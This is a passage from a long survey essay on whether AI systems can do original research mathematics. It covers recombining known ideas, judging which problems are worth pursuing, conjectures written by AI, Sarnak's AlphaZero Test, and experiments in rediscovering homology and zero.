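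Much of what Xie found supports this view. The proof about Thompson's group relies on a theorem from 1983. The missing citations show that the model sometimes built on particular recent papers, and a device can be graded "new" even if all its parts are classical. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is one of the most important results in the release, but according to Leech and colleagues, its 199-page manuscript describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Working this way would also be natural for a system trained to continue existing text. If the view is right, AI's great advantage is breadth, and its discoveries should become rarer once it has used up the connections between existing ideas.

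However, a proof can fit both of the essay's categories or neither, because "counterexample" describes a result and "new use of a known technique" describes a method. The disproof of Hadwiger's conjecture is a counterexample, but it contains a device for which Xie found no precedent. By Leech and colleagues' count, only 78 of the 372 results in the October release (21%) are counterexamples, so for the other 79% the essay's argument depends entirely on the second category.

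Much human research also recombines known ideas. Ruzsa's proof of Freiman's theorem combined Plünnecke's inequality for graphs, a method Bogolyubov introduced in the 1930s, and Minkowski's much older geometry of numbers, yet mathematicians regard it as an important new proof. If this kind of recombination counts as original work, it should also count when a model does it.

Some mathematicians describe their own work in similar terms. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer repeats the common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks and use them again and again. One of Sauer's is to replace a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time. Sauer found this trick, and two papers that developed it, in OpenAI's solutions to two completely different problems. Sauer had not thought of using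 it on those problems, and called the solutions "deeply creative".

In Castelvecchi's article, Daniel Litt says that nobody knows what makes people good at mathematics, or whether they have some "secret sauce" that makes them uniquely creative. This makes it hard to show that AI lacks something human mathematicians have.

Other constructions surprised experts. Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, compared the solution to Erdős problem 1196 to a chess opening that nobody had considered because of "human aesthetics and convention". Terence Tao noted that the solution established a link between numbers and probability, although the model had not used the language of probability. Leech and colleagues also quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who wrote that nobody had imagined proving the quasi-Riemann hypothesis without also proving the full Riemann hypothesis.

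Experts' surprise is good evidence that a model can find combinations of ideas they were not looking for. It can't show that the ideas themselves were missing from the training data, because no expert has read all of it. The essay would accept the first point, since it counts choosing a direction and noticing an unexpected connection as forms of creativity. It reports no case yet of a model developing a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem, but guesses that this will happen sooner rather than later.

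The evidence so far therefore rules out only the simplest version of the recombination argument, in which AI repeats what it has read with small changes. Combining known ideas may still be enough to produce every technique in these proofs, but not every idea humans have had.

### Training a model on old mathematics

*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026) lists criteria for a system that makes discoveries by itself. By their standard, the system has to go beyond the knowledge it started with, but not beyond human knowledge. They would count a theorem as new to the system if the system can't easily prove it from what it already knows.

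This standard suggests a direct test: train a model only on mathematics published up to a certain date and see whether it finds what people found later. If the date were the end of 2010, the test should include two groups of questions. The first would be questions that can be answered with tools already in print, such as the amenability of Thompson's group, since the theorem about maps of a ball dates from 1983. The second would be questions whose only known answers depend on later ideas. For example, Peter Scholze soon afterwards used perfectoid spaces to prove a set of cases of the weight-monodromy conjecture, a problem in arithmetic geometry.

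A model that solved many problems in the first group and none in the second would be good at recombining ideas and apparently little else. If it solved the second group by inventing something like perfectoid spaces, it would be hard to argue that it only recombines ideas. It might also find an unexpected solution with old tools, so experts would have to read its proofs as well as count them. Experts might also disagree about which group some questions belong in. Ruzsa's proof, for example, could go in either group if they were sorting in 1990.

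The test would be difficult to run fairly. Later mathematics can leak into the training data through a web page with the wrong date or a revised edition of an old book. A newer model used to write practice problems or mark answers during training could also pass on later methods. Even the wording of a question can be a hint, as the word "nilpotent" was in Atiyah and Macdonald's exercise. And a model trained only on older texts would have much less training data than today's models, so it might fail for that reason alone. To check whether that was the cause, researchers could train a second model on the same amount of text drawn from all periods and compare the two on the first group of questions.

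Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on research mathematics by early December 2026. Training a model from scratch to be as capable as OpenAI's or Anthropic's best would be extremely expensive, and few organizations could do it. For a narrower test, researchers could remove a single idea by deleting the 1983 theorem and every text that uses it from the training data, and then ask the model about Thompson's group. If the model invented the missing map, it would have supplied an ingredient as well as a new use for it.

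Barkeshli and colleagues also propose a criterion that doesn't require old data. A system runs in a loop, adding its discoveries to its knowledge and starting again, and every round must produce new discoveries. If AI depends on a stock of human ideas, its results should become fewer or less interesting over successive rounds. But a model can always prove more theorems, so the outcome would depend on who decides which ones are interesting.

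## Can AI judge which problems and approaches are worth pursuing?

A system that can always prove another theorem still has to choose which one to attempt, and then which ideas to pursue and which to drop. Mathematicians call both kinds of choice judgement. The evidence about AI is much better for choices within a proof, because there are many records of attempts, whereas people have made most of the choices between problems.

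### Eight ways to look for an example

In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) asked why nearly all of AI's most famous solutions had come from finding an example or a counterexample. He wrote the post on 12 August, a few days after OpenAI announced its ten results, including a bound on Ramsey numbers. He had once worked on that problem and had not necessarily expected to see it solved in his lifetime.

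Gowers doubts one possible explanation, that AI is suited to statements of the form "there is an object with this property", because logical form is a poor guide to what mathematicians do. Ivan Vinogradov proved in 1937 that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes. Formally, the theorem is that there is a number N beyond which this always holds, but nobody would call N an example, since all the difficulty is in finding the primes. Conversely, people who want to prove a general theorem spend much of their time trying to find something, such as an intermediate property that links the assumptions to the conclusion.

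Gowers therefore looked at how people search. He listed eight methods and guessed which of them would suit a language model.

| Method | How it works | What it mainly needs, according to Gowers |
|---|---|---|
| Try standard examples | Test the statement on objects every specialist knows | Knowledge and many attempts |
| Combine standard parts | Build a new object from known ones by routine constructions | He does not say |
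| Leave the object unspecified | Start proving that it has the property, and add conditions when the proof needs them | Judgement |
| Try to prove the opposite | Find the step that resists proof, and look for an object that breaks it | Judgement |
| Correct a failed guess | Work out why the guess failed and change it | Judgement |
| Build the object bit by bit | Satisfy infinitely many easy conditions one at a time | Knowledge and many attempts |
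| Pick at random | Show that a random object has a chance of working | Knowledge and many attempts, unless the probabilities need a new idea |
| Pick a generic object | Show that the objects that fail are negligibly few | Knowledge and many attempts |

For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39, so someone who tries numbers in order will see forty primes before the first failure. Someone who treats n as a variable asks what would force the result to have a factor. Because one of the terms is 41, any positive multiple of 41 works, and n = 41 gives 41 × 43. A computer doesn't need this idea, since it can test the numbers in order instantly.

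### Pruning a search tree

Gowers says that the methods in the "judgement" rows require a "nose", a sense of whether an approach is making progress. He describes its effect as pruning a search tree, in which each branch is a choice in an attempted proof and each leaf is a complete attempt. Pruning a branch means abandoning it without exploring everything beyond it.

Suppose you want to put the numbers 1 to 9 in a three-by-three square so that every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. There are 362,880 ways to fill the square, but you can work out the middle number first. Four lines pass through the middle, and together they contain the middle number four times and every other number once, so their total is 45 plus three times the middle number. This total must also be 4 × 15 = 60, so the middle number is 5, which rules out eight of the nine choices for it.

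The next step is to place the 1. In a corner it would belong to three lines, and the other two numbers in each line would have to add up to 14. Only two pairs do, 5 + 9 and 6 + 8, so the 1 must go in the middle of a side, which leaves four choices. The 9 goes opposite the 1, the 6 and 8 go on either side of the 1 in either order, and these placements determine the remaining numbers. Only eight leaves remain, and all are solutions.

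In this puzzle you can prove that a branch is dead before you drop it, but a researcher usually has to decide without a proof and may drop the branch that contains the answer. Exhaustive search avoids that risk, but it is feasible only when the tree is small. A computer can check all 362,880 three-by-three squares in a moment, but a five-by-five square has about 1.6 × 10²⁵ arrangements, and checking them at a billion a second would take nearly 500 million years. Gowers suggests that AI may so far have succeeded by methods that a person would find very inefficient, on trees still small enough for those methods to work. If so, it has had little need to learn which branches to drop.

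Gowers concluded from his own conversations with GPT-5.6 Pro that models lacked a sense of which approaches were promising. The model often suggested approaches that seemed promising until he thought about them carefully. It also repeatedly claimed to have reduced his question to a narrower one, which he found encouraging at first, but after five such reductions there was no obvious progress. He did not see exactly how models would improve, because published proofs leave out the search that led to them, although human students learn the skill by doing research. He thought that models might acquire it within a year or two, perhaps through training that penalizes them for exploring too many dead ends.

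People can also misjudge what is worth pursuing. Guo and Xie suggested stopping the Pharos run on rational curves an hour before it found the proof.

### A random sample of conjectures

Gowers was trying to explain a list of announced successes. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) points out that such lists leave out the failures and often the number of attempts. Jenne, Brown and colleagues avoided this problem in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) by choosing 200 conjectures at random from recent preprints. They gave the conjectures to three models in turn, passing on only those still unresolved. The last and strongest model was GPT-6 Astra Pro.

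The models proposed counterexamples to 70 conjectures and proofs of 55. A fresh copy of the same model accepted 84% of these answers, but no experts checked them. An AI reviewer classified about 60% of the accepted counterexamples from the first two models as off-the-shelf and the rest as standard constructions. This fits Gowers's account well, although his list influenced the categories. It also suggests that AI is suited to combining standard parts too, the method he did not assign.

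GPT-6 Astra Pro received the 92 conjectures that remained unresolved after two attempts. It produced 11 proofs and six counterexamples, and the reviewer judged that five of the six counterexamples needed a choice that wasn't obvious. So the strongest model could do more than try standard examples. But it had access to the earlier attempts, and seven of its 11 proofs built on them.

The failed attempts resembled those Gowers had described. They typically contained five to eight statements with proofs, and Jenne and colleagues write that they seemed to have almost reached an answer. But neither the length of an attempt nor the number of statements in it predicted whether the next model would succeed. A language model had scored each conjecture in advance for how likely it was to be solved soon. The average score was 0.34 for the conjectures that the models claimed to prove and 0.26 for those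 they left open, but the two groups overlapped so much that the scores would have helped only a little in choosing which conjectures to spend money on.

### Has AI passed Gowers's test?

Gowers also said that AI would convince him it had cleared this hurdle only if it proved theorems by methods that are new and surprising, hard to find by accident, and natural and beautiful in hindsight. His example is the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem.

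The card game SET is a small version of that problem. Each card has four features, such as colour and shape, and each feature has three possible values. Three cards form a "set" if, for every feature, they are all the same or all different. The problem is to find the most cards you can lay out without a set when there are n features instead of four. For a long time the best upper bounds were only slightly smaller than 3ⁿ, the total number of cards. The new method lowered the bound to about 2.76ⁿ. Gowers had never considered anything like this method, and other mathematicians quickly began to find out what else it could do.

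The Riemann hypothesis is the most important theorem AI has helped prove since August. It is clearly a general theorem, so AI's best results are no longer nearly all examples. But Alpöge chose the initial direction himself, which is a large part of ruling out unpromising approaches. No one can tell whether the method will seem natural in hindsight until people understand it.

OpenAI's work since August includes better candidates, because mathematicians can follow them. A September preprint, which Jenne and colleagues count among the year's major results, is about fluid flows that break down in finite time, so it is also a kind of example. The disproof of Hadwiger's conjecture in the October release contains a rule for joining points that is simple once seen, and Xie's search found nothing like it in earlier work. It may meet Gowers's standard. It has not yet been followed by a burst of further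 results, as the cap-set proof was, but two months is a short time to wait for one.

A surprising idea from a model may come from its training data, so Gowers also suggested giving a carefully designed set of problems to weaker models that have seen less of the literature, then looking at what the problems they solve have in common.

### Conjectures written by AI

In nearly all of these cases, someone other than the AI had posed the question. That was also true of Gowers's experiment in May and of the roughly 4,000 problems that OpenAI gave its model. Several research groups have now built systems that write their own problems.

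*Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar, 2026) describes an agent that starts from one paper and traces both that paper's references and the later papers that cite it. The agent records how each theorem it finds changes the setting, assumptions or conclusion of an earlier one, and uses these changes to suggest a next step. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same tools and budget but let it choose its own method.

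One of the starting papers was about Wythoff Nim, a game with two piles of tokens. A player takes any number from one pile or the same number from both, and whoever takes the last token wins. The player to move loses from (1, 2), (3, 5), (4, 7) and so on, a pattern that comes from the golden ratio. The paper proves that if you change the win-or-lose label of finitely many positions, the losing positions eventually follow the old pattern again, shifted by whole numbers.

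Both agents checked whether this also holds for a family of related games and found that whole-number shifts did not fit. The comparison agent went back to the original game and proposed a narrower refinement. The other agent recorded the failure, followed the citations to a 2009 paper in which the shifts were fractions, and conjectured a rule for every game in the family. This is a good example of correcting a failed guess, one of the methods Gowers thought needed judgement.

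Three AI judges compared the two agents' conjectures for each of 30 papers. They preferred the citation-following agent's conjecture 50 times and the other agent's 29 times, with 11 ties. They found the citation-following agent's conjectures more significant and ambitious but less plausible. A mathematician who had written 12 of the papers, and who wasn't told which agent had produced which conjecture, preferred the citation-following agent's for eight of them. That agent's advantage is uncertain because it is not statistically significant when each paper counts once. Kambhamettu and colleagues report that an AI referee rejected some of the conjectures as false or already known, and that nobody has proved any of them. They included no conjectures written by people, so their study can't show whether either agent's conjectures are as good as a mathematician's.

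In *MECA*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated conjectures with an AI system and then tried to settle them. The system develops each conjecture together with part of an argument for or against it, and discards any that it can already resolve. They gave 100 of the remaining conjectures to an automated prover called QED, with five hours for each. It proved 35, refuted 11 and left 54 unresolved. Long and colleagues attribute ten of the 54 failures to flaws in the conjectures, such as a missing assumption or ambiguous wording, and the other 44 to the difficulty of the mathematics.

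These figures show that most of the conjectures were clear enough to work on, but a clear and difficult conjecture can still be dull. Another system used GPT-5 to generate 78 conjectures about the distribution of primes. *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (2026) acknowledges that a person must often still judge their novelty and significance.

### Questions chosen by people and by machines

The brothers-in-method of these systems are programs that choose among questions people have already asked.

 

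Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026), in *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, tried both approaches in Banach space theory, which studies mostly infinite-dimensional spaces with a notion of length. Experts proposed five problems they considered substantial, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro found the main proof of each. Four proofs were essentially correct as written, and the fifth needed a good deal of reorganization. Because the problems were selected, these results do not give a success rate.

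The experts had reasons for wanting the answers. Kevin Beanland came across one of the questions in 2008 while trying to sort certain operators into a hierarchy, and the natural way to do so depended on the answer. The experts were less reliable judges of what AI could do. One researcher had proposed the fifth problem with little expectation that the model would solve it.

For the automated part, a program searched papers for phrases such as "we ask" and "we do not know", and listed 1,433 papers. AI agents then decided which questions to attempt. They recorded 228 claimed proofs or counterexamples that awaited human review, and 256 questions that the literature had already answered, directly or by implication. People had reviewed 41 other claims, accepting 31 and rejecting ten. Acuaviva and Acuaviva note that questions found this way are often not central to a field, though answering them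 can still tidy up the literature.

| Questions | Who wrote or chose them | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 200 conjectures from preprints | Mathematicians wrote them; the researchers sampled at random | 55 proposed proofs, 70 proposed counterexamples, 75 unresolved |
| 18 research projects | Experts proposed them | QED solved 5 |
| 100 new conjectures | AI wrote them | QED proved 35, refuted 11 and left 54 unresolved |
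| Questions in 1,433 Banach space papers | Mathematicians wrote them; AI agents chose among them | 228 claimed answers awaiting review, 256 already answered |

The same prover settled 46% of the AI-written conjectures and 28% of the experts' 18 projects (*QED*, 2026), which suggests that the AI-written conjectures were easier. But many of the projects it failed on were famous old problems, so the comparison is unfair to the AI-written conjectures. Mathematicians' conjectures are not a very high standard either. Some of the counterexamples Jenne and colleagues collected were as simple as a graph with a single point, a case the mathematicians had probably meant to exclude.

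People also tend to raise more new questions in their work. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026) compares public accounts of AI results on 11 problems with 58 human papers on the same problems. The human papers gave significantly more space to limitations and questions for later research. Genre may explain part of the difference, since someone announcing that AI has solved a problem has less reason to discuss what remains open.

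### Can a model recognize an interesting question?

When a system can generate conjectures faster than anyone can read them, it needs a way to pick out the good ones. Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, asked people and language models to rate how interesting school contest problems were. The models' average ratings broadly agreed with people's, but they tracked difficulty much more closely. Difficulty accounted for about 47% of the variation in a typical person's interest ratings, and for 90% or more in the reasoning models' ratings. A system that rates problems this way would tend to overlook an easy question that opens up a subject. The models tested are now old, and contest problems are very different from research problems.

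*What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) instead used professional mathematicians' choices. Contributors to Mathlib, Lean's library, mark some theorems as main results, include some in lists of important theorems, and refer to some by name. Gangloff tested whether simple measurements, such as the lengths of the statement and proof, could predict these choices. Given one theorem that mathematicians had singled out and another from the same subfield that they had not, the measurements ranked the first higher in 78% of cases for main results and 83% for the other two groups. A 2024 language model that saw only the statements scored 76% to 81%, and the two methods combined scored 81% to 87%.

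Mathematicians' taste is therefore partly predictable, even with an old model. But several of the measurements require a proof, which a conjecture doesn't have yet. A system that learns from past choices will also learn existing taste, and may give a low score to a question that would change that taste.

### Who should decide?

Some mathematicians believe that choosing questions will remain a human task, but the computer scientist Boaz Barak argues against relying on this in *Math after AI*, published on Windows on Theory in August. Solving an open problem is the easiest way to show that a result is new and interesting, so it was the obvious way to convince people who doubted AI could do research. The long list of solved problems therefore reflects what people asked AI to do, and is weak evidence that it can do nothing else. Barak writes that anyone who believes AI is inherently incapable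 of posing problems, writing exposition or building theories is "bound to be disappointed".

Barak is making a prediction and does not name a system that already does these things well. The conjecture-writing systems give the prediction some support because they can produce precise questions that an expert is willing to compare and rank. They have not yet produced a question that many mathematicians have chosen to work on.

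*What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) takes the opposite view, that the central work of mathematics "remains deeply human". Both views are claims about what AI can do, so evidence could settle them. Researchers could give mathematicians a mix of questions written by people and by AI without saying who wrote each one, let them choose which to work on, and check several years later which questions had led to further research.

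The recommendations for doctoral students on Proofs and Prompts, written by symplectic geometers, state that mathematicians "must remain the sole judges of the interest of a result", and that delegating this judgment to a machine is never acceptable, however intelligent the machine. This is a claim about who ought to decide, so an experiment could not refute it. Someone could accept it and still believe that AI will choose good problems.

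Barak comes close to this position. Nobody can predict which curiosity-driven research will prove useful. In 1940 G. H. Hardy thought number theory had no military use, but it later became the basis of much modern cryptography. If AI chose the questions, it could take decades to learn whether it had chosen as well as people would have. Barak therefore thinks it would be unwise to remove people from the process any time soon, and also values curiosity for its own sake.

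Barkeshli and colleagues distinguish an AI whose discoveries interest the AI itself from one whose discoveries interest people. The first could develop a separate "AI mathematics" that people already know or don't care about. Whether universities and funders should pay for that depends on what they want mathematics for, not on how capable the AI is.

Mathematicians could not look at every possible open question, even if everyone agreed that they should be the only judges. When Acuaviva and Acuaviva extended their search to all modern preprints in functional analysis, the program found 42,483 passages that might contain one. Mathematicians can make the final judgment on the passages they read, but they will need a program to select which ones they see first.

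## Can AI create new concepts and theories?

People can only ask a question in terms that somebody has already defined. Nobody could have asked whether every group is sofic before mathematicians had the concept of a group. Barkeshli and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of discovery: solving an open problem, and finding a concept that helps to solve one or opens up many new directions. AI has a long record of solving open problems, but there is much less evidence about whether it can find such concepts.

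### What a concept does

The idea of a group grew out of attempts to solve equations. By the middle of the sixteenth century, mathematicians had formulas for equations of degree two, three and four, and they spent more than two centuries looking for one for degree five. Around 1770 Joseph-Louis Lagrange asked why the old formulas worked. Suppose a degree-four equation has the unknown solutions r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄. There are 24 ways to rearrange them, but the expression r₁r₂ + r₃r₄ has only three versions:

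r₁r₂ + r₃r₄, r₁r₃ + r₂r₄ and r₁r₄ + r₂r₃.

These three numbers are the solutions of a degree-three equation that you can write down from the original one, so the harder problem reduces to an easier one. Five solutions have 120 rearrangements, which give an expression one version, two versions, or at least five, so the problem cannot be reduced to an equation of degree three or four in this way. Paolo Ruffini and Niels Henrik Abel later proved that no general formula of the old kind exists for degree five.

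Similar patterns appear elsewhere. On a seven-hour clock, the powers of 2 run 2, 4, 1 and then repeat. On any clock with a prime number of hours, the number of hours minus one is a multiple of the length of such a cycle. A cube has 24 rotations, four of which keep the top face on top, and 24 divided by 4 is 6, the number of faces. One could prove each of these facts separately.

All three examples involve groups of reversible operations. Suppose a group contains a smaller group with h members, and g is an operation outside the smaller group. Following each of the h members with g gives h more operations, all different and all outside the smaller group. If any operations are left, repeating this with one of them gives another h, and so on until none are left. These batches never overlap, so the size of the whole group is a multiple of h. This argument explains why eight of the 24 rearrangements,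 and not nine, leave r₁r₂ + r₃r₄ unchanged. It also applies to the cycle on the clock, the rotations of the cube, and groups that nobody had thought of when Lagrange was writing. Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system*, suggest that the new definitions may have mattered more than the theorem about degree five that prompted them.

### Sarnak's AlphaZero Test

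The number theorist Peter Sarnak has proposed a test of whether a machine can do mathematics without inherited concepts. According to Gamburd, Sarnak thought that AI's olympiad results revealed more about the olympiads than about AI, and his former student Jacob Tsimerman asked what would change his mind. Sarnak presented his answer in a lecture in January 2025 and again in August 2026. He calls it the AlphaZero Test, because AlphaZero studied no human games. A prover with no outside data or theory would be given the Ramanujan conjecture as Srinivasa Ramanujan stated it and asked whether it is true.

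The conjecture, from 1916, is about the numbers that appear when you multiply out

x(1 − x)²⁴(1 − x²)²⁴(1 − x³)²⁴ … = x − 24x² + 252x³ − 1472x⁴ + 4830x⁵ − …

Ramanujan proposed that for every prime p, the number in front of xᵖ is at most 2p^(11/2) in size. For p = 5, the number is 4,830 and the limit is about 13,975. Small cases like this can be checked directly, but Pierre Deligne didn't complete the general proof until 1974. He had already shown that these numbers can be extracted from counts of solutions to certain equations on a p-hour clock, and he then proved a general limit for such counts. He relied on étale cohomology, a theory that Alexander Grothendieck and others had built to study equations on a clock with methods designed for shapes.

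Sarnak expects a prover to fail this test, and to fail to prove most theorems whose known proofs depend on a body of theory. Mathematicians use theories to understand and communicate ideas, and he expects a prover only to extend them, as the chess engine Stockfish extends human theory. If he were wrong, people would know that statements they care about are true without knowing why, and he thinks they would have to "rethink what mathematics is".

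A prover could pass in two ways. It might find an enormous proof that uses only elementary arithmetic, in which case Deligne's theory was a convenience for humans. Or it might invent something like étale cohomology on the way, which would show that machines can create theories. Somebody would have to read the proof to tell which it had done.

The test would not fairly compare the prover with a single mathematician. Ramanujan knew a great deal of relevant mathematics and still did not prove his own conjecture, and Deligne, who did, built on Grothendieck's theory. Mathematicians as a community did start from nothing, but they needed thousands of years, so a failure might only mean that the prover had too little time. Giving it everything published by 1916 would better match what a person starts with.

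The comparison with AlphaZero is also imperfect. Boston Review describes an argument circulating among mathematicians that AlphaZero solved Go after people said AI never could, and that mathematics is a game too. AlphaZero learned from games that each had a definite result. A proof checker can similarly determine whether a proof is correct, but no equivalent test exists for whether a definition is good.

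Asking today's models Sarnak's question would prove little, because Deligne's work is in their training data. AI's solutions to open problems don't settle it either. OpenAI's September proof that a fluid flow can break down in finite time drew on constructions that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed by hand, so Gamburd puts it on the Stockfish side of Sarnak's distinction. The same is true of the Riemann proof, which builds on Stepanov's method and theta lifts.

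### Finding the holes in a surface

Researchers have begun with concepts much simpler than étale cohomology. Aggarwal and colleagues chose its predecessor, homology, which measures the holes in a shape. Homology goes back to Leonhard Euler's observation in the 1750s that a solid with flat faces satisfies V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F count its corners, edges and faces. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. People later found exceptions, such as a picture frame, for which V − E + F = 0.

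The explanation involves loops of edges. Here are two surfaces made of triangles, from the researchers' data:

| | Sphere | Torus (the surface of a ring) |
|---|---|---|
| Corners | 315 | 313 |
| Edges | 939 | 939 |
| Triangles | 626 | 626 |
| V − E + F | 2 | 0 |
| Independent loops | 625 | 627 |
| Independent loops that border a patch of surface | 625 | 625 |
| Loops left over | 0 | 2 |

On a sphere, every loop borders a patch. A torus has two independent loops that don't, one running around the hole and one passing through it. For any surface of either kind, V − E + F is 2 minus the number of independent loops that don't border a patch.

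The system, which Aggarwal and colleagues first described in March 2026 and revised in November, tries to find this connection through a contest between two agents. A conjecturing agent controls a program that fits formulas to the data. A sceptical agent chooses which surfaces the program is given and tries to stop the first agent from reaching a provable statement. An automatic prover tests each conjecture, and the round ends when one passes or after fifty attempts. The conjecturing agent gets the most reward for a provable statement, a little for a longer one, and none for mentioning holes.

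The full system found statements that connect the two quantities. The researchers then removed one part at a time to see what each contributed.

| Version | Statements that used the leftover loops | Proved statements that used the leftover loops or V − E + F |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 5.7% | 12.7% |
| No reward for provable statements | 3.2% | 7.0% |
| No sceptical agent | 4.6% | 5.9% |
| Formula-fitting program alone | none of 750 | none |

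Rewarding provable statements made the system use the leftover loops more often. Topologists arrived at the idea in a similar way, while trying to prove and repair Euler's formula. The sceptical agent's effect on that column is less certain because the margins of error overlap.

The system ran on an ordinary laptop, and the researchers had made the answer easier to find. The quantities they supplied included the number of independent loops and the number that border a patch, so the system had to discover the subtraction but not the idea of counting loops. The researchers believe they have essentially met a challenge from the mathematician Michael Harris, who asked whether an AI could rediscover V − E + F by itself. But Harris wanted it to start from Euclid's axioms and make its own constructions, which is much harder.

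Aggarwal and colleagues also gave the data to leading language models, as columns of unlabelled numbers, and asked for an interesting formula. Homology appears many times in these models' training data, so they only had to recognize it. Across six versions of the request, Claude Fable 5.2 recognized it in 12 of 60 attempts, and GPT-6.2 Astra in none. With a much stronger hint, to look for "invariants of shape", Fable succeeded in ten out of ten attempts and Astra in one out of ten. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, printed the same two surfaces as in the table above, called the difference between them "a real coin-flip", and then connected the numbers with a topic in the theory of fractions.

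This is surprising from models that can prove research theorems, but they were asked for something interesting, with no mention of surfaces, so a formula about fractions may be a reasonable answer. The test shows that the models often miss a familiar concept when nothing in the question points to it, but it can't show whether they could invent a new one.

### Can a language model discover zero?

Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026), in *Nothing from Something*, avoided the problem of prior knowledge by training their own small models. They generated 10,000 sums such as 2 − 1 + 4 + 5 = 10. The symbol 0 appeared at the end of numbers such as 10 and 20, but never by itself. They then tested the models on sums such as 3 − 3 = 0 and 2 + 6 + 0 = 8. Some models had first learned English from a large collection of web pages, from which the researchers had removed as many numerals and mathematical symbols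 as they could.

None of the models, with or without English, worked out what zero does on their own, but they learned it quickly once the training data contained some examples. After training on 64 sums involving zero, the model that knew English got more than 60% of the test sums right, and after 1,024 it got more than 90%. It needed about half as many examples as an identical model without English. Perhaps knowing words such as "nothing" helped, but the researchers did not test this.

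The researchers also left out each of the other digits in turn. The models did best when the missing digit was in the middle of the range, such as 4 or 5, and worst when it was 0 or 9. When the researchers switched to base 8, the hardest digits were 0 and 7. The models seem to have been able to fill a gap between familiar digits but had trouble going below the lowest or above the highest.

The largest of the main models had 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and had to answer without writing out any intermediate steps. Two models with about a billion parameters also failed. Training may also have pushed the models away from the right answer, since 0 never came directly after the equals sign in 10,000 examples. The researchers had also supplied the symbol, so the models only had to guess how it behaves, whereas the people who first treated zero as a number had to see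 a reason to have one.

### MathZero and the criteria for discovery

In *MathZero, the Classification Problem, and Set-Theoretic Type Theory* (2020), David McAllester asked what an AlphaZero for mathematics would need. The rules of the game could be a formal system like the one behind Lean, but it is less obvious what would count as winning. McAllester proposes classification as the goal. The player chooses a concept and lists all its examples, treating two as the same if they differ only in the names of their parts. Finite sets then differ only in size, so listing them gives the player the whole numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. For groups with four members, the list has two entries.

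Barkeshli and colleagues use the name MathZero for a system that starts with only the foundations and must rediscover all of human mathematics. This is more demanding than Sarnak's test, because nobody tells the system which statements to consider. The closest attempts are small and have so far rediscovered elementary facts. One such program, Minimo, starts from the axioms of arithmetic and learns only from its own conjectures and proofs.

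An April 2026 paper stated that there was no generally accepted case of an AI making a mathematical discovery on its own, except by searching a space that people had defined. Within weeks, the disproof of the unit distance conjecture made that judgement out of date. But the paper's ten criteria for autonomous discovery require more than solving a given problem, and a single system should meet all of them.

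| Criterion | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Can express new theorems and concepts | Met |
| 2. Produces proofs that others can check | Met |
| 3. Can tell whether a theorem is new | Partly; OpenAI's October manuscripts left out close earlier work |
| 4. Proposes theorems and proves them | Met on a small scale; QED proved 35 of 100 AI-written conjectures |
| 5. Proposes new definitions | Partly; Danus defined a tangent bundle for every matroid, but people had asked for one |
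| 6. Selects a few proposals as discoveries | Partly; one agent settles on a single conjecture for each paper it studies |
| 7. Gives reasons for the selection | Partly; the same agent traces its conjecture through earlier papers |
| 8. Produces a research programme | Not met |
| 9. Independent tests confirm the selection | Met for some solved problems, but for no major concept |
| 10. Keeps making discoveries as it adds them to its knowledge | Not shown |

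One way to meet the seventh criterion is to measure how much a definition shortens everything else. Suppose a body of mathematics takes 1,000 symbols to write down, and one expression of 12 symbols occurs in it ten times. Replacing each occurrence with a one-symbol name leaves 890 symbols, and the definition adds 12, so the saving is 98. Some existing programs choose their definitions this way. The measure favours concepts that shorten what is already known. The idea of a group would have scored low in 1770, when most of the mathematics that now uses it did not exist.

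The eighth criterion requires a system to judge which statements it could prove and which are worth proving. The best evidence is the partial result on the Riemann hypothesis in August. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis and left every mathematical choice to it. Claude generated more than 600 initial ideas, coordinated about sixty other agents, and proved that more than 66% of the zeros lie on the critical line, where all of them would lie if the hypothesis is true. The previous record was about 42%. Claude therefore found a worthwhile goal it could reach when it could not prove the hypothesis itself. But a person had chosen the subject, and Claude did not continue to further questions, as a research programme would.

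Xie found no new foundational theory in the October manuscripts he examined. At the end of November, Aggarwal and colleagues knew of no concept created by an AI working alone that was as clear and significant as homology or the group. It may be too early to expect one, since mathematicians took about a century to get from Lagrange's work to the modern definition of a group.

### Do machines need fewer concepts?

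AI may have less use for new concepts than people do. Venkatesh, in *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, points out that a concept packs many ideas into one, so that a long argument can fit into a person's limited memory. A machine that handles the long argument saves the same effort, so machines and concepts "compete for a similar function". In an appendix to one of his papers, Venkatesh helped build an elaborate theory just to find out whether a certain number was positive or negative. He likes the theory, but says he and his co-authors wouldn't have bothered with it if a machine could have answered the question.

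He also compares his own solution of an olympiad problem with that of AlphaProof, part of Google DeepMind's 2024 olympiad system. The problem is to find all positive whole numbers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a stops changing once n is large enough. For a = 2 and b = 3, it keeps changing. When n is 5, the two numbers are 35 and 245, and their greatest common divisor is 35. When n is 6, they are 67 and 731, and it is 1.

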